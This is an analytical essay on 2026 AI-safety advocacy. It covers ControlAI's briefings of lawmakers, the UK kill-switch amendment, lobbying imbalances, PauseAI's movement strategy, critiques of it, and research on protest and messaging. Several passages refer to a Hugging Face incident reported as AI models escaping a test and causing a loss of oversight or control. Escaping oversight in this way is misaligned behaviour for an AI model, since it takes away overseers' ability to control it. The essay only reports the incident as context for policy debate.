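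Fourth, the signatory makes a public statement. The post counts twenty such statements on extinction risk. Some went well beyond the text the signatories had signed. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, signed a call for "binding regulation" and then argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should be able to agree on "a prohibition on superintelligence". Browne (2026) compares the danger with that of nuclear war.

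The last step is parliamentary action. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the first, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second, on a possible moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support. A month later he argued for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. A minister must reply to such debates but doesn't have to act on them.

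In the Commons on 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, tabled New Clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the clause, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. It would also have required ministers to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the clause could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

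### What became of the kill switch

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June and sent it to the Lords without the power. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had also signed ControlAI's statement, proposed a kill switch again. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net", for use only as a last resort.

The government refused. According to a BBC report carried by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could keep running or developing it. This is a reasonable objection to the clause as a defence against superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to Sobel and Clement-Jones's other, narrower aim of stopping a malfunctioning system in a British data centre from damaging British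 infrastructure.

In October the government tabled its own AI clause, and people disagree about how strong it is. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and that it was added so late that Parliament had almost no chance to examine it. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, thinks the clause barely begins to address the problem. Miller's *Cyber security* describes it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

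ControlAI asked for a power to switch systems off, and the government took a power to find out what went wrong. It is unclear how much credit ControlAI deserves for that. Sobel's clause had raised AI emergencies in the same bill four months before the Hugging Face break-in, and Clement-Jones kept the issue under discussion. But Miller writes that the break-in is "widely seen" as the reason for the new clause, and ministers might well have responded to it without the advocates' work. The advocates plausibly made it easier for the government to act quickly once it wanted to.

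### More briefings and a harder request

By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Canada is the best test of whether the method works in other countries. One staff member there met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and a parliamentary committee held hearings at which Miotti, MIRI's Malo Bourgon and others testified. More than thirty Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign.

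The British total seems to have slowed. It was 125 in early May and, on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* in August, still "over 125". A rounded number can hide some growth, but a rush of signatures after the Hugging Face incident would have been worth advertising. ControlAI had meanwhile found well-connected help. The Labour peer Luciana Berger was by July "leading the charge" for the campaign, in the words of Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

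In September ControlAI's supporters asked for more. Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to support it. The signatories included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they also wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

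Dozens of parliamentarians have now publicly endorsed a ban in their letter, which settles part of the uncertainty about what the earlier signatures were worth. The government rejected the bill. It did take up the G20 idea eleven weeks later, but the institute's letter is a more obvious cause of that than the parliamentarians' letter, and Burnham's principles contain no ban.

### How does 125 signatures compare?

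To judge whether the British campaign was unusually successful, lgonza and the co-author compared it with eight others, chosen to differ in method, size and subject. They looked at how many supporters each had recruited, how long it took, how many staff worked on it and what advantages it started with.

| Campaign | What supporters signed or joined | Supporters | Time | Staff working on politicians |
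|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a Climate and Nature Bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Call for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | 80, after a peak above 130 | 15 years | 3–5 |
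| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 politicians | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Pledge on Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace | Pledge to vote on climate | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK | Parliamentary groups on development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 |
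| Friends of the Earth, Big Ask | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. On the post's figures, only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask worked at a similar speed, and both had more help. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. The Big Ask had the singer Thom Yorke, about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI began without insider founders or celebrity supporters. At that time, the only sitting legislator anywhere found to have signed a statement about extinction risk from AI was the US congressman Ted Lieu.

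The result is less striking when the two campaigns are compared on the same basis. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs. Counting Westminster alone, ControlAI recruited about 70 a year and the People's Pledge 87. The post's claim that ControlAI had reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians appears to contain the same mistake, dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster. The correct figure is between 6% and 7%.

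The efficiency claim is also shaky. The authors calculate that ControlAI won 31 signatures a year for each staff member working on Parliament, more than Zero Hour did with its grassroots campaign. But they also estimate that Zero Hour won about 45 a year with one or two such staff, or between 22 and 45 each, so ControlAI could be ahead or behind depending on how many staff Zero Hour had.

The signatures don't all reflect the same level of commitment either. MPs sign parliamentary motions by the hundred, and the authors reasonably treat that as a smaller commitment than backing a statement about human extinction. They rate ControlAI's request as a "high" one. But much of the text concerns binding regulation that the government had already promised, and a backbencher risks little by asking their own side to keep a promise. The speed with which MPs signed may be due as much to the wording as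 to the briefings.

A larger problem is that gathering signatures doesn't guarantee a change in the law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that changed the UK's constitution. According to the paper, ControlAI has achieved nothing comparable, and both of those campaigns built support among the public as well as in Parliament. All eight campaigns it is compared with are well known and fairly successful, so the comparison can't show how often a campaign gathers plenty of signatures and then stalls.

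We also don't know how many of the 125 would have spoken up without ControlAI. The authors argue that the effect must be large because politicians had acknowledged extinction risk so openly only in Britain. But Britain was a likely place for that anyway, because it had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where governments including its own signed a declaration that mentions loss of control, and it had an institute studying the problem. The hearings in Canada are better evidence, since Canada had done less to prompt them. ControlAI could have tested its effect by writing to a random half of Parliament first and comparing the two halves a few months later.

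Finally, the post is not neutral. Some ControlAI staff founded the Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on the draft, and the post ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. To its credit, the post discloses all this and includes enough of its figures for readers to check the sums.

### Does access make groups ask for less?

The usual worry about insiders is that they will soften their demands to keep their access. A group that has spent years earning a minister's trust may drop demands that would embarrass the minister, and may eventually stop noticing that it does so. Something similar can happen with companies. Transformer describes a fear of "safetywashing", in which labs use the presence of safety advocates as cover while they build ever more powerful systems. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, complained that some people in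 AI safety still see certain companies as the "good guys".

ControlAI's British campaign partly fits the worry, since its staff asked politicians to sign a statement much milder than the ban Miotti wants. NC12 was also narrower than that ban. It would have let ministers respond to an emergency but would not have stopped anyone from building the systems that might cause one.

ControlAI's demands have become harder over time. Its Canadian campaign, which opened before the Hugging Face incident, asked lawmakers for a prohibition. In September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for AI development to be "paced", ControlAI could easily have joined them and been welcome in more meetings. Miotti instead wrote, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that simply slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat, and said ControlAI had shared a draft bill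 for a ban with congressional offices of both parties. So far, the mild British text looks more like a first step than a retreat. Taking a harder line was easier because ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, who can offer or withhold less than ministers can.

MIRI is the strongest case against the worry that groups soften their demands to keep access. Its draft treaty was the most demanding proposal of any group with access to Congress, and MIRI did not weaken it. For a long time MIRI had trouble getting heard. After Coxon's resignation, MIRI's Nate Soares went to Washington to meet one representative. He told Matt Stieb of Intelligencer, in an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi, that about six members of Congress came through the room, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" about how much time was left and what to do. MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had persuaded Greg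 Casar, co-author of the American ban bill, of the danger.

The obvious explanation is that the summer's events made members of Congress want to hear from someone who had been warning about the danger for years. A group that had softened its warnings to fit the politics of 2024 would have been less useful to them. But this is one anecdote, told by Soares himself, and the alarm seems to have helped everyone who knew the subject, including groups with more modest demands. The president of METR and the head of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI at around the same time.

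None of this rules out less visible concessions. Outsiders do not know which clauses an adviser left out of a draft because an official disapproved. MIRI also had little access to lose by staying blunt. A group that depends on regular meetings with ministers would be a harder test, but such a group is the least likely to publish what it gave up.

### Who else is in the room?

Companies meet ministers far more often than advocates do. From transparency records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its supporters. ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI, industry had 314 of about 350 meetings, or 8.7 for every meeting with anyone else. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had more of these meetings than everyone outside industry combined. Twelve AI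 organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, some of them three at once.

These figures show who met ministers, while ControlAI mainly talked to backbenchers, so the two efforts barely overlapped. The figures also omit companies' contacts with MPs and political advisers. A large gap is to be expected in any case, because ministers want investment, and private companies have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Many of those meetings were presumably about building projects rather than blocking safety laws.

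Access on this scale can also be lost when departments or leaders change. DSIT has since been abolished, and ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026, when Keir Starmer was in charge. When Burnham took over in July, advocates and companies both had to introduce themselves again, which is easier for a firm with a large government affairs team than for three people.

The companies' advantage may come more from the government's fear of losing access to their models than from meetings. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a British law requiring developers to allow independent testing, a day after the head of MI6 suggested that they must permit it. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Reynolds argues that developers are mostly in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their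 best models if it regulated them. He said that having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having every company and no rules.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the European Union. If the EU's much stricter AI rules caused the whole difference, which is doubtful, they would have delayed or blocked about four releases in a hundred. That is a real loss, but Reynolds spoke of losing access to frontier models altogether, and nothing in the figures points to a loss on that scale. A company might still be less patient with a country of Britain's size than with the EU.

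Reynolds hardly lacks information. He spoke six days after his prime minister quoted the institute's warning to Parliament, and after a committee of MPs called for a regulator with the power to pause risky training. His government accepts much of what advocates say about the danger but still doesn't want to pass the law. The awareness gap explains why British politicians ignored superintelligence in 2024. By late 2026 the obstacle was a judgement about what Britain stood to lose, which another briefing on extinction wouldn't change. PauseAI had always expected briefings to stop working at about this point, and thinks that only voters can push ministers further.

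## Can a mass movement supply the missing pressure?

PauseAI believes that briefing politicians works only up to a point, partly because of a conversation at a conference it held at the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament (MEP), agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes build their case around that request. They imagine ControlAI giving an MEP an excellent briefing. The MEP more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and her voters haven't raised the issue. If her constituents had spent the previous six months telling her they cared, she could have acted on the same briefing and defended doing so.

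Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians with fund managers. A manager who loses money when everybody else does keeps their clients, but one who loses alone goes out of business. Similarly, a politician who ignores AI risk along with everybody else is fairly safe even if they turn out to be wrong. A large movement means that politicians who want to speak up don't have to do it alone.

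One MEP's remark is weak evidence for this, since "I agree, but I need public support" can also be a polite way to end a meeting. Jonathan Reynolds is a better example of the problem. He ruled out a British testing law even though his government accepts much of what advocates say. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They answer that companies and states now have very strong incentives to keep developing AI, which seems right.

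### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause requires:

1. a public mandate, visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
2. agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers that staying out looks unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

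PauseAI claims to supply the public mandate, the political will and the capacity to react. It mostly leaves elite opinion to credible experts and the framework to policy organisations such as MIRI.

The claim about political will in major powers is the hardest to believe. A treaty would need the United States and China. PauseAI US is a separate body that PauseAI doesn't control. In mid-2026 PauseAI had no organised presence anywhere in Asia, though it was making contacts there, and it is hard to see how a protest network would operate in China. PauseAI has a better chance of influencing a country that could bring other countries together, as Britain did for the Bletchley Park summit, and that may be the most its European chapters can offer.

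### Roles, signals and the whirlwind

PauseAI borrows much of its strategy from writers on earlier movements. Bill Moyer, a movement strategist, argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once. Citizens make concern about the problem seem normal. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI and MIRI do. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents, the role PauseAI wants, organise the citizens into a lasting force. Da Rui and Fournes expect readers to mistake PauseAI for rebels because it holds protests, but they say the protests are meant to show how many people care and how seriously.

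Moyer's scheme explains why PauseAI doesn't usually write policy. It is less useful for deciding whether AI safety needs more organisers, since it treats every role as essential. Da Rui and Fournes themselves call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic.

Charles Tilly, who studied social movements, held that leaders take notice of movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. His account gives advocates of a mass movement an answer to the common objection that thousands of clumsy letters from amateurs won't persuade anybody. On this view, the letters show a politician how many voters care enough to write, and the people who brief politicians do the persuading. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person show the movement's worthiness.

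PauseAI's own tools may weaken the signal it sends to politicians. Activoice, its email system, lets a supporter send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute, and one campaign across twelve chapters produced thousands of emails. But an email that is so easy to send shows less commitment than giving up a Saturday to march. ControlAI's experience in Britain, where each signature took 1,000 to 2,000 emails, suggests that politicians have noticed this.

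The most important idea for PauseAI's plans is the "moment of the whirlwind", from Mark and Paul Engler's book *This Is an Uprising* (2016). In such a moment, an event brings out far more people than a movement's regular supporters. Politicians briefly consider things they had ruled out, but only a movement that already exists can use the moment.

*One year of PauseAI UK* describes two ways the chapter could help to win a pause. One needs a whirlwind, in which a serious AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster. The other needs 10,000 dedicated volunteers who lobby like the American sugar industry, which once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. Each MP would have twenty volunteers in their constituency, ready to turn up together, though covering all 650 constituencies would take 13,000 people. The sugar lobby's callers were defending their own jobs, whereas extinction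 still seems abstract to much of the public. Da Rui and Fournes accept that movements tend to do better when members are protecting their own interests, and expect AI safety to become that kind of movement as people see how the issue affects them.

### How many people have turned up?

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Two people came, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By June 2026 the chapter estimated, very roughly, that attendance was doubling every seven months.

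| Date | City | Turnout | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | PauseAI UK's first protest |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | PauseAI protest |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at its peak | Joint march with Pull the Plug |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Days before Hugging Face reported its break-in |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen, or "dozens" | A Thursday, nine days after Coxon's warning |
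| 1 November 2026 | Berlin | About 90 | The day before a government digital summit |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | The Saturday before Trump was due to meet Xi |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds", or roughly 1,000 | PauseAI UK's own march |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds | Pull the Plug's march |

Reports differ on how many people attended the November march in London. ETV Bharat put attendance at roughly 1,000, while Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both wrote of "hundreds". If attendance had doubled every seven months since February, about 710 people would have come. So PauseAI UK is ahead of that trend if ETV Bharat's figure is right, but may be behind it if only hundreds came.

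Steady growth won't be enough in either case. Starting from 1,000 marchers and doubling every seven months, PauseAI UK would reach a million in autumn 2032, but Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The mass-march scenario therefore depends almost entirely on a whirlwind.

Protests in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices, did not grow after the summer's events. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds of people outside the companies' offices in July, before the public had heard of the Hugging Face incident. In September, with Coxon's warning still in the news, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen, although the rally was on a Thursday morning, a bad time for a protest. About 150 came on a Saturday in November, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Enikos'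 *Stop The AI Race*. The organisers had announced rallies in about twenty cities. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) gives the organisers' count of 90 for Berlin two weeks earlier.

Sign-ups rose much faster than turnout. In mid-2026 about 200 people a month, or nearly 50 a week, were applying to volunteer for PauseAI. Weekly applications doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. Foot writes that "tens of thousands" joined PauseAI UK's campaign in the same period. The figures probably count different things, perhaps volunteers in one case and names on a mailing list or petition in the other. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said that handing out flyers in Brixton had never been easier.

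Coxon's posts were the nearest thing so far to the triggering event in the whirlwind theory. They got perhaps 100 million views, and PauseAI got 681 volunteers that week across seventeen countries, or about one for every 150,000 views. Ten weeks later it brought between several hundred and 1,000 people onto the streets of London. This is a real increase, but not the surge that the Englers describe. PauseAI can reply that it always expected the trigger to be a disaster, and nobody died in 2026. It can also say that it wasn't ready, since it had adopted a professional structure only months before and expected its money to run out in October. Both replies are fair, but together they could explain any small turnout, which makes the theory difficult to test before a disaster happens.

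A simpler reason may be that the volunteers didn't know anyone else involved. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, and the best predictors of who went and who withdrew were knowing other participants and having organised before. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account by one of the speakers at a march of about 150 people in San Francisco, reaches the same conclusion about AI, reporting that virtually everybody there knew somebody else who was going, despite all the flyers. Many people can sign up in a day after a frightening headline, but they may still not know anyone in the movement. PauseAI's slower work of training organisers and starting local groups is meant to help them meet others, so some of September's volunteers may yet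 turn up.

### Have politicians responded?

Nobody has yet shown that a march changed a government's position on AI. Andy Burnham's speech warning about an AI tipping point came nine days after the November march in London, but the cyberattack and the AI Security Institute's letter explain it better. At most, the marchers may have made the speech easier to give.

PauseAI has had more success with insider tactics. At its Brussels conference, which eight MEPs attended, Brando Benifei, one of the lead legislators on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI so that it could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. Sixty-three politicians signed PauseAI UK's 2025 open letter to Google DeepMind, and several of the MPs among them spoke in the Westminster debate that the chapter proposed that December. The German chapter has briefed more than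 40 members of the Bundestag. These efforts didn't need a crowd, but they suggest that PauseAI's volunteers can get meetings, which is part of what the sugar-lobby scenario requires.

The best evidence that public opinion can move legislators on AI comes from a fight in which PauseAI played a small part. In 2025 the US Senate considered a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Right-wing populists, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, channelled public opposition to it, and 99 senators voted to strike it out. Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* discusses this vote at length and draws a lesson opposite to PauseAI's.

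### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published his argument about two weeks before MIRI's book came out in September 2025. He doesn't deny that public support matters, but he thinks AI safety already had it and that organising it would spoil it.

Leicht worries partly that a movement would drift from its aim. He argues that fear of extinction alone won't fill a movement, so organisers will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits without losing their way because they could count deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction go down, so members have no shared way to tell whether a change of course is working. Leicht adds that specific demands on AI go out of date quickly, while movements change their demands slowly.

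Drift leads to co-option because the worries that brought people in are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Leicht expected politicians to compete for their support before the 2028 US presidential election. A politician can please a vaguely anti-AI crowd in many ways that do nothing about dangerous systems.

Another risk is guilt by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so what protesters do will define it for everyone else. Leicht expects opponents to blame every blunder on the whole field, including policy experts who had no part in it, and to point to funders that the experts and protesters share.

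His most original objection is about astroturfing, the presentation of a paid or centrally organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. The senators believed that the opposition to the moratorium was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer. If a funded group had spent the previous year building a movement, those supporters could have traced the phone calls to that group and dismissed all of them, including the ones people would have made anyway.

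Leicht and PauseAI disagree about why organised supporters matter to politicians. PauseAI sees them as votes, which count the same whoever persuaded the voter. Leicht sees them as more like a sample of public opinion. On this view, a politician cares little about 5,000 activists themselves but a great deal if they reveal what millions of other people think, and a sample assembled on purpose reveals very little. Both are probably right about different politicians. An MP with a small majority might care about twenty determined constituents for their own sake, whereas a US senator deciding how to vote on a national law wants to know what the country as a whole thinks.

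Leicht would rather see narrow groups that can credibly speak for particular people, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

### Which objections survive?

Da Rui and Fournes don't mention Leicht, but they discuss most of his worries in a list of ways their movement could fail. They guard against drift and co-option with a single demand, shared messages and a charter that binds every chapter. They stay non-partisan and try to keep their distance from general hostility to AI.

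The record so far is mixed. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came to the joint march in February because of present-day harms ended up supporting a pause. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a first-hand account, praises Fournes's speech but describes the day as a whole as a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about water, data centres and stolen artwork. By November PauseAI UK was marching under its own name, and Anews described placards about extinction and artificial general intelligence. PauseAI can evidently keep a march focused on its own concerns when it runs the event.

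PauseAI has much less control over the wider movement. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, the supporter list of the conservation charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland has grown from 400 to 4,000. A News reported that Pull the Plug's march in December included campaigners against data centres from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Governments could satisfy many of these people by refusing planning permission for some data centres, which would do little to stop a company from training the same model elsewhere. Leicht's objection therefore still holds, though it applies more to the anti-AI movement as a whole than to PauseAI. PauseAI can argue that this movement is growing whether or not anyone organises for a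 pause.

Da Rui and Fournes's list does not include the astroturfing objection. They could answer that sign-ups jumped when news broke, not when PauseAI launched a campaign, as one would expect if the concern were genuine. But opponents can make the charge even if it is false. Opponents of regulation called Coxon's resignation a coordinated plot when the reporting showed only that advocates had amplified it. Pull the Plug has made the charge easier to believe. Its *Let People Control AI* describes a "non-violent grassroots movement" set up by ordinary people, while the group's organisers told the Guardian that it is backed by an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. An honest donor may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but this is the kind of fact that Leicht expected opponents to use.

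Leicht's alternative, narrow groups, has the same weakness. These groups need money too, and he likes them partly because outsiders wouldn't identify them as mainly concerned with AI safety. If a journalist found AI safety money behind a group that claimed to speak for artists, the group would look more like astroturf than PauseAI does, because PauseAI puts its demand in its name.

He also assumed that a lack of general political support was unlikely to be the main obstacle. A year later the concern was much more visible, but Trump still wanted AI companies to police themselves, and the British government still didn't want a law requiring independent tests. Unorganised public support stopped a bad bill in 2025, but it hasn't been enough to pass a strong one, which takes more sustained pressure. No one has yet shown that a movement could supply that pressure.

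### Disruption and the radical flank

Guilt by association depends a lot on how protesters behave. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40, some of whom came from the disruptive climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. In the autumn of 2026, four members unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner in a London hotel, where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. They shouted until people wrestled them out, then posted the video on Instagram. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, had never taken direct action before and said she wanted to show others that they weren't powerless. A month earlier, another member had climbed onto a chair at a packed AI conference and made a speech that drew 153,000 likes.

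These actions cost little and reach far more people than a march of a few hundred, but it is less clear that they change anything. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that the protest, which had a counterpart at DeepMind, got plenty of press coverage but no response from either company. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and is believed to be the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

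Fournes calls disruption "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to set off an "immune response" in the public and to let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. Whether he is right depends partly on the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's militant wing helps or harms its moderate wing. Several studies of other movements have measured this effect or something close to it.

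- Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments in which people read about protests for various causes. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked roads or damaged property. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the cause itself.
- Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. When one faction used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate faction as less radical and supported it more, although nothing about the moderates had changed. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.
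- Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support Friends of the Earth more. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the whole country saw the same news and there was no comparison group.

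Together, the studies suggest that disruption makes the groups that use it less popular but can help more moderate groups in the same movement. If so, Fournes would be right about Pull the Plug's own reputation but possibly wrong about its effect on PauseAI's. But the benefit depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Leicht makes the same point about the environmental research, and thinks AI safety groups are very unlikely to make themselves distinct enough. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades when Just Stop Oil appeared, while few people could say how PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI differ.

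Events in 2026 partly bear him out. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups faced questions afterwards, although PauseAI had split from Stop AI's founders two years earlier because it wouldn't accept even non-violent lawbreaking. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in the same article against confusing groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want to regulate it. The attack doesn't seem to have hurt the insiders. ControlAI kept winning over lawmakers, and METR and Apollo testified in the Senate.

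PauseAI's rule is to disown anyone who advocates violence and refuse to work with them. Pull the Plug doesn't break that rule, since interrupting a dinner isn't violent, and the two groups organised the February march together. But da Rui and Fournes also say they won't ally with groups whose tactics undermine their long-term aims. If Fournes meant what he said about direct action, it is hard to see how PauseAI could march with Pull the Plug again unless one of the groups changed its position.

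Lubrano expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent, particularly if governments ignore demands for accountability and democratic control. In the autumn, vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Da Rui and Fournes argue that frightened people will find more hostile outlets if nobody offers a peaceful one. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Leicht doesn't address the possibility that they are right. If funders followed his advice and stopped supporting movement-building, the 681 people who signed up in one week of September would still be frightened, and some would look for another group to join.

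## Who joins, and how do members shape the aims?

PauseAI's founders started it because they feared extinction, but extinction seems to be the AI risk least likely to move other people to act. The best evidence comes from a pre-registered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements.

### What moves people to act

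Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The Lab tested eleven arguments, as it explains in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. They ranged from environmental damage, job losses and biased algorithms to surveillance and extinction at the hands of a superintelligence. Environmental damage came first and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, gives four of the scores on the Lab's index:

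| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, so the Lab had some evidence of what people did as well as what they said they would do. Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action. People were also more willing to act if the harm was happening now or threatened somebody they felt responsible for. Extinction from a future superintelligence fits neither condition well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) suggests further reasons why this prospect might not move people to act. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find it hard to imagine technology improving exponentially, and a story in which everybody dies leaves no one to rescue.

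A score of 100 marks the top of an index, so the scores rank the arguments but don't show how many people each one moved. If each participant read a single argument, only about 300 people read each one, and arguments with similar scores could easily have swapped places by chance. Extinction's last place looks more solid, because Trippenbach and colleagues also found it there when they tested messages on 1,063 people. The most effective messages in that test were about jobs and children. The Lab's job argument did only moderately well, and according to the essay, its trial didn't cover children's use of AI companions. It is therefore fairly clear that extinction mobilises the fewest people, but much less clear which argument mobilises the most.

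These results describe the average person, so they matter less to PauseAI than they seem to. PauseAI UK's lobbying plan needs 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or about one British adult in 5,500, and a trial of 3,467 people might well include none of them. An argument that bores most people but persuades a few to volunteer much of their free time could be a good way to find organisers, even if it wouldn't draw a large crowd to a protest. The Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the related risk that messages which work in a survey won't get anybody to protest.

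The trial also predates the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation. If people respond to harms that are already happening, a real case of AI models escaping a test should have made loss of control more persuasive. PauseAI had its record week for volunteer applications right after Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, which seems to contradict the idea that talk of extinction puts people off. But only a tiny share of the people who saw the warning applied.

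In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious found that one story using both kinds of argument worked with American men and women of both political leanings. It begins with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moves to the Hugging Face incident, and only then to people using AI to cause catastrophes or seize control, and to AI as a threat in its own right. It ends with government testing, a duty to report incidents, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls. A group that told this story would find it awkward to end by asking for a pause, since the story leads listeners to expect guardrails.

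### Plenty of support, but how much does it matter to voters?

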